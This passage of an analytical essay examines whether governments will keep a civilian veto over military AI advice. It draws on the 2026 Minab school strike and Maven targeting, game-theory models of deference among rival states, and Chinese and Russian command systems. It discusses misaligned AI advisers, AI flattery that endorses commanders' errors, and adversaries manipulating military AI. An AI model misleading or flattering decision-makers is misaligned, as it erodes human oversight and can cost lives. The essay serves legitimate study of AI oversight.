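Step 2 leaves out that deference can also end in visible disaster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gave at least 168 in March, citing UN and Iranian officials.

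The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017 and play markings by 2018. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Maven therefore listed the site as a military facility and recommended it as a target for the first day. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed it.

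People disagree about how much of this was the AI's fault. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied on Maven too heavily. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Former military officials cited by Military Times blamed humans for feeding the system stale data. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said humans kept final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no published reporting shows an AI deciding on the strike by itself.

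The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but O'Connor reported on 26 November that it still hadn't released them. Officials had said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

Minab shows that deference can cause a public scandal. More than 120 House Democrats and 46 Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about the strike within two weeks, and UN investigators later found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime. But it also shows that blame for deference can be spread across many people and mistakes. The officials described an accumulation of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision: an analyst's note in the wrong system, a database nobody corrected, a rushed schedule, staff who expected too much of the software, and too few people to check. Nine months later, the US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

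The next day, an Iranian drone strike killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that a surviving officer filed a complaint alleging that leaders had ignored warnings about the post's weak defences, and that he named two generals. The Army's report concluded that everybody had made every effort to prevent the deaths, so the allegation may be wrong. Even so, critics could accuse particular people of ignoring a warning, which is harder to do after Minab.

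The public can occasionally learn of an averted disaster, too. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East the previous spring. As Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells it, an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to interpret the ship's cargo manifest, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation, which one source said "almost started a war."

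This near miss left a record, contrary to step 2. Still, the record took months to emerge, came from anonymous sources and credited no individual with stopping the operation. It exists because the report contained a factual claim about cargo that somebody could check. If officials had refused to board the ship because they thought a confrontation with China unwise, nobody could have shown afterwards that they were right.

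Some senior officers drew a cautious lesson from 2026. In May, AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. Bradley can imagine AI choosing targets, but said people would need to be confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended. Melissa Johnson, his command's head of acquisition, said AI was there to enhance operators' judgment, not replace it. An analyst at Special Operations Command wrote the false report about the Chinese ship, but no published source connects that episode with Bradley's remarks.

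The officers were asking for restraint, but Hegseth, their civilian boss, wanted speed. His AI strategy, announced in January, aims to remove barriers to the technology, and he has insisted on using it in any way the law allows. A stronger civilian veto would therefore not by itself have meant more caution, although people debating vetoes usually picture civilians struggling to keep control over an AI that the military trusts.

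Public failures like Minab could still help preserve the veto by making deference riskier for leaders. In the earlier calculation, a leader who took a quarter of the blame for following bad advice vetoed only plans that were more than 80 percent likely to be mistaken. If scandals raised that share to three-quarters, the threshold would fall to about 57 percent, close to the 50 percent that would be best for the state. But voters or investigators would have to connect the failure to a particular leader's decision to defer, which is hard while the findings are secret. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters most, because otherwise the military can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

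The most concrete response to Minab so far has been better software. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. The feature is sensible and may save lives. But it also means that officers who say the AI already checked the target will be right more often, and leaders will need a better reason to refuse.

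## What changes when a rival defers fully

Blame can gradually weaken a veto even in a state with no enemies. Step 3 adds a foreign rival whose leaders always follow their AI, and so never lose a battle by overruling it. Such a rival makes a state whose leaders still use their veto worse off, but that doesn't mean they should give the veto up. In the simplest version of the contest, they should make the same choice whether or not the rival defers to its AI.

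### A war over a prize

Two states are heading for a war that is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each can keep its civilian veto or defer fully to its AI. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one defers, its chance rises to 60%, which adds 1 to its expected winnings.

Deferring can also harm a state. Let *x* be the expected harm that a state does to itself by giving up its protection against a misaligned adviser, and let *y* be the further harm to its rival, since an AI that misdirects one country's army may damage both countries. *x* includes only harm that the veto would have prevented, because a state that keeps its veto also has an AI adviser and still suffers from whatever its leaders fail to catch. If misaligned advice would do an average harm of 4 to a state and its leaders can prevent a fifth of that, *x* is 0.8.

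A state can then expect:

| | Rival keeps its veto | Rival defers |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps its veto | 5 | 4 − *y* |
| State defers | 6 − *x* | 5 − *x* − *y* |

Deferring changes the state's result from 5 to 6 − *x* against a rival that keeps its veto, and from 4 − *y* to 5 − *x* − *y* against a rival that defers. The gain is 1 − *x* in both cases, so the state does better by deferring whenever *x* is below 1. The harm from the rival's AI, *y*, doesn't affect the choice because the state suffers it whether or not it defers.

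If both states reason like this, both end up worse off. With *x* at 0.8 and *y* at 0.4, each would get 5 if both kept their vetoes. A state that deferred alone would get 5.2, so both defer. Once they do, the odds are even again, because the advantage of 1 came at the other state's expense. Each state also carries both risks, so it gets only 3.8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If *x* is above 1, keeping the veto is best even against a rival that defers. With *x* at 1.5 and *y* still at 0.4, a state facing a deferring rival gets 3.6 if it keeps its veto and 3.1 if it gives it up. The rival's policy has already lowered the state's payoff by 1.4, and copying that policy would lower it by another 0.5.

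A leader in this game who says "we have to defer because they do" is therefore mistaken. The rival's deference is a reason to regret the situation, but it does not make deferring worthwhile if it wasn't already.

The threshold of 1 depends on how much deferring helps and how much the war matters. If deferring improved the odds only to 52-48, the threshold would be 0.2. If instead the prize were worth 100, the threshold would be 10, though a misaligned adviser could probably do more damage in a war that important. The value of *x* depends on how well the veto works. Leaders who could stop two-fifths of the harm from misaligned advice instead of one-fifth would raise *x* from 0.8 to 1.6, above the threshold of 1, and would then do better to keep the veto whatever rival they faced.

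We can't tell from the evidence on AI planning where a real state would fall, because the Air Force's trials covered only narrow problems and nobody has measured the advantage in a whole war.

### A war that a state can't afford to lose

In the first game, a small improvement in the odds is equally valuable wherever it comes. In war it often isn't, because a country can lose several battles and recover, then lose one more and collapse.

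Suppose instead that two states fight ten engagements, and a state is beaten if it loses seven or more. Each state has an even chance of winning an engagement unless only one of them defers to its AI, in which case that state has a 60 percent chance. If both keep their vetoes, each has about a 17 percent chance of being beaten. If one defers, its chance of being beaten falls to about 5 percent and its rival's rises to about 38 percent. If the rival then defers as well, both chances return to about 17 percent.

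Deferring now lowers the risk of defeat by about 12 percentage points against a rival that keeps its veto, and by about 21 points against one that defers. The benefit is larger in the second case because a state that expects to lose six engagements is close to defeat, while one that expects to lose five has some margin.

If the harm to a state from being beaten is 10, those reductions are worth about 1.2 and 2.1. A state should defer whatever its rival does if the harm from deferring, *x*, is below 1.2, and should never defer if *x* is above 2.1. Between those values, for example at 1.5, it should keep its veto if its rival does and defer if its rival defers. Two such states could therefore settle into either both keeping their vetoes or both deferring, and neither would gain by switching alone, although both would be better off with their vetoes.

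Step 3 depends on this situation, which is a matter of what the leader believes about the rival as well as what the rival does. At an *x* of 1.5, a leader should defer if they think the chance that the rival defers is above about 35 percent. At 1.2 the threshold is only 3 percent, so a slight suspicion would be enough. At 2 it is 89 percent.

But the pattern reverses for a fragile state. If losing four of the ten engagements is enough to defeat it, deferring cuts its risk of defeat from about 83 to 62 percent against a rival that keeps its veto, but only from 95 to 83 percent against one that defers. Weak states would therefore gain more by deferring first than by following a rival that already defers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

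Both games also assume that an AI's failures are independent, like coin tosses. The same paper notes extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems, and a trick that worked once might work repeatedly. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the enemy has found such a trick. A deferring state then loses 80 percent of its engagements if the enemy has the trick and about 36 percent if not, so it still loses 40 percent on average. But its chance of being beaten overall rises from 5 percent to about 11 percent, which halves the benefit of being the only state to defer. A state that defers in every case also gives its enemy a good reason to look for such a trick, because no human will step in when the advice becomes strange.

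### Defeat and imitation

Competition could push states towards deference in three ways. States that keep their vetoes could be conquered, they could copy states that win, or their leaders could give up the veto out of fear before any war has tested it.

Conquest is now far too rare to have much effect. According to Fazal's *State Death*, about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but few states have disappeared since 1945. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found that violent state death, meaning conquest and occupation, virtually ceased after 1945.

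A rough calculation shows that conquest would be slow to eliminate states that keep their vetoes. Suppose that 5 percent of these states die each decade, a rate that would have removed about half of them between 1816 and 1945, and that deferring to AI halves the rate. The ratio of states with vetoes to states without them would take more than 250 years to halve. If the initial rate were 0.5 percent per decade, it would take nearly 2,800 years.

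Even in the more violent period, good military decisions may not have saved states. Fazal's 2004 study found that a state's power was only tenuously linked to its survival and that its location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Better military advice might not have done much to help a buffer state such as eighteenth-century Poland.

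But conquest could become common again. Fazal credits its decline largely to a norm that the United States has upheld, and warns that the norm could erode if American power or preferences changed. In an essay on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Fazal notes that the last attempt by one country to conquer another recognised country outright had been Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A small country beside an expansionist power might reasonably give the risk of extinction more weight than it would based on the averages alone.

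Losing a war can also bring down a government without destroying the state, as happened to Argentina's military rulers after the Falklands War in 1982. But the next government would have to decide what went wrong. It might blame its predecessors for overruling the AI, starting the war, or buying the wrong AI.

Imitation is quicker because it doesn't require any state to disappear. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states more alike, as those that do badly copy those that do well. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other European armies set up general staffs on the Prussian model.

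A habit of deference is harder to see than a general staff, though. Foreign officers studying the American campaign against Iran in 2026 could learn how quickly Maven had produced targets, but would find it much harder to learn how often anyone had rejected its recommendations. The obvious lesson would be to buy similar software and work faster, which a state could do while keeping its leaders' veto on the larger questions.

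The results of wars are also poor evidence for or against a veto. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that deferring to AI raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent and that it has no effect. If a deferring state then wins a war, the leader should be only about 55 percent confident that deferring helps. Six wins in ten wars would justify the same confidence. Wars are too rare to show reliably whether deferring helps, so governments that conclude it does will mostly be reacting to one or two dramatic victories.

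### Fear before any war

Fear of a rival can lead a leader to give up the veto even without a war. In the ten-engagement game, a leader with an *x* of 1.5 gives it up on suspecting even a 40 percent chance that the rival has done so. If the rival's leader learns of this and gives up the veto in response, the first leader's suspicion becomes correct.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that may have been sound but fails because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money. States could lose their vetoes in the same way. Each might have been willing to keep its own, but all would give them up because they had heard that human judgment was about to become a fatal handicap.

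*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns against treating "the other side might be doing it" as a reason to let AI into decisions about war. The threat may exist only in people's perceptions, and some of the warnings about it come from companies that sell the tools and may have exaggerated it.

The clearest official statement of this kind of reasoning is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future," concludes that speed wins, and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

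In terms of the first game, this is a claim that *x* is below the threshold. Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk and doesn't define alignment. He also doesn't distinguish a model that sometimes ignores instructions from one that pursues its own aims, although *x* would be very different for each.

The sentence, like most of the memorandum, is about how quickly the department adopts AI. Besides the 30-day rule for new models, the memorandum creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible blockers. Officials must also review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

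The memorandum doesn't remove a civilian veto or require the president or the secretary to follow an AI's advice. A departmental memorandum couldn't take away the president's authority. Issuing this one was an exercise of civilian control, since a civilian secretary was telling a cautious bureaucracy to take more risk.

The memorandum could still make the veto harder to use. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth wants every priority project measured on how fast it deploys and how quickly it completes an operational cycle, with monthly reports to the deputy secretary. The memorandum doesn't say whether those measurements include the time a plan spends waiting for a civilian's questions. If they do, the questions would count as delay, and officials would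 see that delay every month. They would learn of the benefits of review only by chance, because the memorandum sets no measure of how often people catch a mistaken recommendation.

### The race to the precipice

In the two games, each state has only two choices, but a government can also give up its safeguards a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that kind of choice for teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

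Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

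When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each weighs two effects of cutting its safety slightly. The cut raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also makes a disaster more likely if the team does win, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

and if that comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

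If μ is 2, differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as cutting corners. With two teams and maximum enmity, *s* is 1 and there is no disaster. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers that chance to 20 percent. Competition alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome in this model, which also depends on how many teams there are and how much they dislike one another.

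Surprisingly, the model also shows that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33 percent if each knows its own capability, and about 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When capabilities are public, a team with a close competitor takes risks to stay ahead, and its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At maximum enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3, and a team with a lead of 1 or more can take every precaution.

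For vetoes, we can treat *s* as the share of important advice that civilians really examine. In this model, unlike the simpler games, leaders can weaken the veto without abolishing it. Each government can cut its reviews slightly in response to the other's last cut, and no single cut has to look reckless. Armstrong and colleagues call this process a ratchet. It resembles step 4 more closely than a sudden switch to full deference does.

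The model also gives a reason to question Hegseth's conclusion. The memorandum describes the United States as already ahead of its adversaries in military AI. Under the model, the United States can keep its safeguards if its lead is large enough, and only a narrow lead would justify giving them up.

But the model fits war less well than a race to build something, because it has a single winner and only the winner's carelessness matters. In a war, both states can suffer from bad advice, and the loser usually still exists and may get another chance. Information can also be less harmful than the model suggests. In the ten-engagement game, a leader with an *x* of 1.5 who learned for certain that the rival had kept its veto would have no reason to give up their own.

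### Deference as a threat

A state might also hand decisions to a machine because the machine can't back down, even if its judgment is no better than a human's. This idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how negotiators can gain by limiting their own choices. If a buyer can't pay more than a certain price, the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale.

Suppose a rival would gain 2 by seizing an island unopposed and lose 3 if it had to fight. It will seize the island if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 40 percent. It will therefore attack if it thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the president would fight. If it knows that an automatic system will respond, it won't attack, so the president benefits from being unable to choose.

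Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would launch a nuclear response automatically. Johnson (2023) explains in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that the more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing the other side's nerve. The Soviet Union built a similar system, called Perimetr or the "Dead Hand", to retaliate automatically after a nuclear attack. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control.

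The danger of fully automating retaliation is that nobody can stop the system if it makes a mistake. A fully automatic system would have had nobody like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a false satellite warning of a US missile attack in 1983. Johnson wrote in 2023 that nuclear powers agreed, at least for the time being, that an accidental nuclear war would outweigh any benefit of automating retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions more recent assurances from several governments but expresses doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them.

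This gives a state a reason to defer that the first two games leave out, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A threat to respond automatically works because the response is fixed and the enemy knows it, whereas an AI adviser exercises judgment. If it serves the state's interests, it may well recommend giving up the island once the rival has taken it, because fighting would do the state more harm than losing the island. A promise to follow such advice wouldn't deter a rival that expected it. To gain the advantage that Schelling described, the state would have to publicly bind itself to an AI with instructions to retaliate even when retaliation was a bad idea. A president's secret veto would weaken the threat if the rival found out about it.

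Schelling's argument therefore supports giving up the veto over a few threats, most of them so dangerous that governments have the strongest reasons to keep a human in charge. It does little to support following the AI's advice on convoys, air patrols or the timing of an offensive, where refusing to back down would deter nobody.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

The pressure on vetoes is an example of a broader worry. In 2025 Kulveit and others proposed that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. As Jedlička summarises it, AI systems replace people in one activity after another because they do the work better. Companies stop needing workers, AI-generated material reshapes culture, and AI comes to run the state efficiently but with little say for citizens. Institutions serve human interests less and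 less, and eventually the process becomes practically impossible to reverse.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states must bring AI into command and control to stay competitive, but warns that the speed of events could reduce the human's role to clicking "accept, accept, accept." It also insists on human oversight of key military decisions, even though the competition it recommends threatens that oversight.

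Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out the people who would resist, so every feedback makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The Cold War offers some support for this view. Fujimoto and Benz recount how the United States and the Soviet Union kept looking for an advantage with bigger warheads, more warheads on each missile and better defences, until the resulting instability led them to negotiate limits. This kind of restraint can also end, since the last major treaty between the two countries, New START, expired in February 2026.

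A rival might also respond to full deference with sabotage instead of imitation. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To deter one another from seeking AI dominance, states would threaten to disable the AI projects of any country that tried. If a deferring state had to expect attacks on its AI, its advantage would be smaller than 60-40. But the threat could make a crisis worse, particularly if each side depended on its AI to interpret what the other was doing.

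*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on an online forum, raises a different objection. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and the dozens of people who control them have every reason to stay in control. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single prisoner's dilemma. Aligned, truthful AIs would warn them before competition led them to lose power. The notes add that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake.

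The first game supports part of this. If *x* and *y* are both zero, two states that defer get 5 each, the same as with their vetoes. Competition would have taken away their leaders' real authority, which matters to anyone who values elected control for its own sake, but it would not have made either country less safe.

The objection is much weaker when the AI may be misaligned, which is the case the veto exists for. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that if alignment isn't solved, competition pushes people towards relying on misaligned AI, and the forces that would protect them become much weaker. Leaders can't count on a truthful adviser to warn them about a misaligned one if they don't know which they have. The few people who would need to cooperate include the heads of rival governments, who may be at war when they most need to trust each other.

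How long a state could keep its veto while rivals defer to their AI depends on whether the resulting losses accumulate. A large power could indefinitely accept a single loss of 5 percent of its relative strength. But losing 1 percent every year would halve that strength in about 70 years, and leaders would feel the pressure long before then. The disadvantage from overriding the AI recurs with every decision, which suggests that the losses would accumulate. However, most of the disadvantage arises during wars and crises, and in the years between them a country can replace its ships and aircraft without overruling advice about how to use them.

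## Whether any state would defer fully, and who could tell

Step 3 of the argument assumes that a rival's leaders always follow their AI, or that other governments believe they do. China and Russia are the usual candidates, but neither has announced such a policy. Their rulers may have reason to trust a machine more than they trust their generals, but they wouldn't necessarily trust it over their own judgment.

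### Why a suspicious ruler might want an AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim (2026) calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. By August only two of the commission's seven seats were filled, by Xi and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) reports that the official explanations included corruption and endangering the Party's absolute control over the army.

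The PLA also has doubts about its lower-ranking officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for things they struggle to do: judging a situation, understanding what superiors want, making operational decisions, deploying forces and handling surprises (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*). An AI adviser could in principle help with all five.

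*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. At least one sought a system to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". The paper suggests that distrust of officers' judgment may be one reason the PLA wants such systems. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), the same researchers add that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to its inexperienced officers. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that continuing corruption among senior officers could prompt the leadership to seek AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty.

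An AI has no troops with which to stage a coup and no faction to promote. It also suits centralised command, because a single adviser that reads every report is very useful to one person who makes all the large decisions. In such a system, there is no parliament or court to ask why that person followed the AI's advice.

### Why the ruler would probably keep the last word

A ruler who distrusts his generals has a reason to let an AI overrule them. Xi could order every commander to follow the AI's plan and still reject any plan himself, so the army would defer fully even though he did not.

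Party doctrine favours that arrangement. Under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that the demand for a loyal army dominates Chinese defence policy. A ruler who won't tolerate an independent-minded general has little reason to hand command to an AI that he can't arrest and whose reasoning he can't fully inspect. Full deference would also give power to whoever trains and updates the AI, so the ruler would have to worry about their loyalty instead.

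The PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, insists that a human commander keeps final authority over AI-enabled operations. Lim found that articles saying so rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles mentioning AI rose slightly more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Lim found these articles by keyword, and everything in the newspaper needs official approval, so they show what the PLA is committed to saying, which may differ from what its officers believe or do.

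For years, articles in the army's newspaper have mostly defended the authority of commanders, whom Xi seems to distrust. If he made those commanders obey an AI, he would contradict those articles without giving up any of the Party's control.

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated publications and found little about AI acting outside human control. They found none specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", and suggest that the PLA may assume that its AI will be. This makes full deference a little more plausible, because a ruler who took an AI's loyalty for granted would have less reason to keep a veto over it. But Wang and colleagues can't tell whether PLA researchers are uninterested in loss of control, discuss it in classified journals or leave it to civilians.

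### The "AI commander" and what China has fielded

The most striking Chinese example is a "virtual commander" that Jia Chenxing and colleagues at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College described in a peer-reviewed Chinese journal in May 2024. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that it had supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, but was confined to the laboratory. No one has reported that it has commanded real forces.

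The researchers built the program to play the top commander and respond to surprises in simulations that test the PLA's war plans, because senior officers are too few and too busy to do this often. According to Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, the program looks for similar situations in its memory and settles for a satisfactory plan instead of searching for the best one. The researchers limited its memory to imitate human forgetfulness, and they can adjust its personality. Because they wanted it to imitate a human commander, including human flaws, the project provides little evidence of whether China's leaders would follow a machine that judged better than they did.

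The PLA could still use data from thousands of simulated wars to train a real adviser, which Nouwens expects it to want. But the data would have gaps. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, points out that the PLA's simulations lack the chaos of real combat, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

There is little evidence that the PLA uses AI to make command decisions. Wang and colleagues found numerous reports of PLA units using AI in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up command decisions. The procurement requests show what the PLA wanted, not whether it adopted anything, and their small budgets and deadlines of three to six months suggest they were for prototypes. CW Pakistan, a trade site, describes a Chinese AI system for battalion command as already deployed. That is a real step if true, but a battalion has only several hundred soldiers,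 and its commanders don't make strategic decisions such as whether to blockade Taiwan.

### Advice built on flattering reports

An autocrat's AI may also give worse advice than a democracy's, even with identical software. Lim argues that purges teach officers to report what their superiors want to hear, and that these reports then become data for the AI. At the end of 2025, China's Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results, so the leadership evidently knows about the problem. *PLA Daily* discusses both fabricated data and the quality of AI training data, but Lim found no article among roughly 57,000 that connected the pressure to lie with the data that military AI would use.

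Suppose an invasion needs eight ready brigades. Only six of the army's ten brigades are ready, but frightened commanders report nine. An AI that reasons perfectly from those reports will recommend invading. A general who had visited the barracks might know the real number, but might not say so after a purge.

The damage would be uneven. Lim notes that systems trained largely on sensor data, such as those that track submarines, depend much less on what officers write. The distortion would be worst in advice about whether the army is ready to fight, where a ruler who distrusts the officers would most want help.

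The AI might flatter the ruler as well. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu reports a *PLA Daily* warning that models tend to endorse their users' errors, which in command could validate choices already made and hide the alternatives. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, concluded that ChatGPT-like tools could bring command systems either large gains in intelligence work or catastrophe. So Chinese military writers know that an AI can give bad advice, even if they write little about an AI with aims of its own.

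### What Perimeter automated

Russia's ordinary system for ordering a nuclear launch, Kazbek, depends on people, although Russia is often cited as the country that has already handed this decision to a machine. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) explains that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase that can send a permission code, and that a launch requires codes from at least two of them.

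Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", is the backup in case an attack destroys Kazbek and the military's other command systems. It can fire command rockets that broadcast launch orders to any surviving missiles. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and in 2011 the head of the rocket forces confirmed that it was still on duty. In a later interview, translated by the blog Russian Defense Policy, retired general Viktor Yesin said that Russia had improved it.

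Accounts differ on how autonomous it is. A RAND paper on inadvertent nuclear war describes it as allowing a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Ryabikhin says that its capabilities are officially unknown and that reports of AI software at its centre are unconfirmed.

The fullest account of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel whose interview with *Wired* is the basis of IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. He said someone senior had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and tested whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and got no answer, it passed launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. On his account, the system automated attack detection and the transfer of authority,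 but people decided when to arm it and whether to launch.

Perimeter may even have protected human judgment. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a hobbyists' page, attributes to Yarynich the view that the system guarded against hasty decisions based on unverified information. A leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to find out whether a warning was false.

Perimeter is weak evidence that Moscow would follow an AI adviser, because it gives no advice and is designed for one response to one situation, in which the usual decision-makers are probably dead.

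The Soviet early-warning system is a closer precedent. Ryabikhin reports that its designers planned to let an operator help judge the satellites' warnings through a separate visual channel, but later removed that channel. The chief designers argued that leading professionals had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. This is the same reasoning as step 1, and it prevailed in the system that produced the false alarm of 1983. But operators could still report that they thought a warning was false, so even these designers did not defer fully to the algorithm.

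There is much less recent public evidence about AI in Russia's high command than in China's. The clearest episode of 2025 came in July, when former president Dmitry Medvedev made a threat alluding to the Dead Hand, Russia's semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system, also called Perimeter, during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. The next day Trump announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines in response to Medvedev's statements. Nothing suggests that Perimeter itself had changed.

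### The same orders from different leaders

Suppose a foreign spy obtained 100 recommendations from Xi's military AI and learned that he had approved them all. The approvals alone wouldn't show whether he deferred fully to the AI or reviewed each recommendation carefully and found none to refuse.

The list would reveal more if careful leaders refused plans often. A careful leader who vetoed 2 plans in 100 on average would have about a 13 percent chance of approving 100 in a row. If the spy had initially thought full deference and careful review equally likely, 100 straight approvals would raise the chance of full deference to 88 percent. If a careful leader vetoed only 1 plan in 1,000, the same approvals would raise it to just 52 percent. No number of approvals could make the spy certain of full deference, though a single genuine refusal would rule it out.

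Foreign governments rarely get such a list. They see software purchases, exercises and the final orders to troops, which could be identical in both cases. Nouwens concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. Its leaders' willingness to refuse AI advice would be even harder to measure.

A flattering AI would make deference even harder to detect. If it learned to recommend whatever Xi already wanted, he would never need a veto, and observers would see him always follow its advice even though he was still making the decisions.

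Governments also have reasons to mislead one another about how much they defer to AI. A government that wants its threats to look automatic may exaggerate its reliance on machines, as Medvedev's remark arguably did. One that does defer may hide it, because an enemy who knew would try to deceive the AI. In *Foreign Affairs*, Probasco and colleagues describe how militaries might do this by flooding social media with false signals or disrupting commercial satellite images. China's public insistence on human command is therefore weak evidence, since China would have good reason to say the same if it did defer.

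### The missile gap

Governments have overestimated rivals before, at great expense. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

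The real Soviet intercontinental force was tiny, and the United States was ahead. Ryabikhin writes that at the end of 1960 only one rocket division had the R-7, the first Soviet missile able to reach the continental United States, while ten had shorter-range missiles. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 intercontinental launchers.

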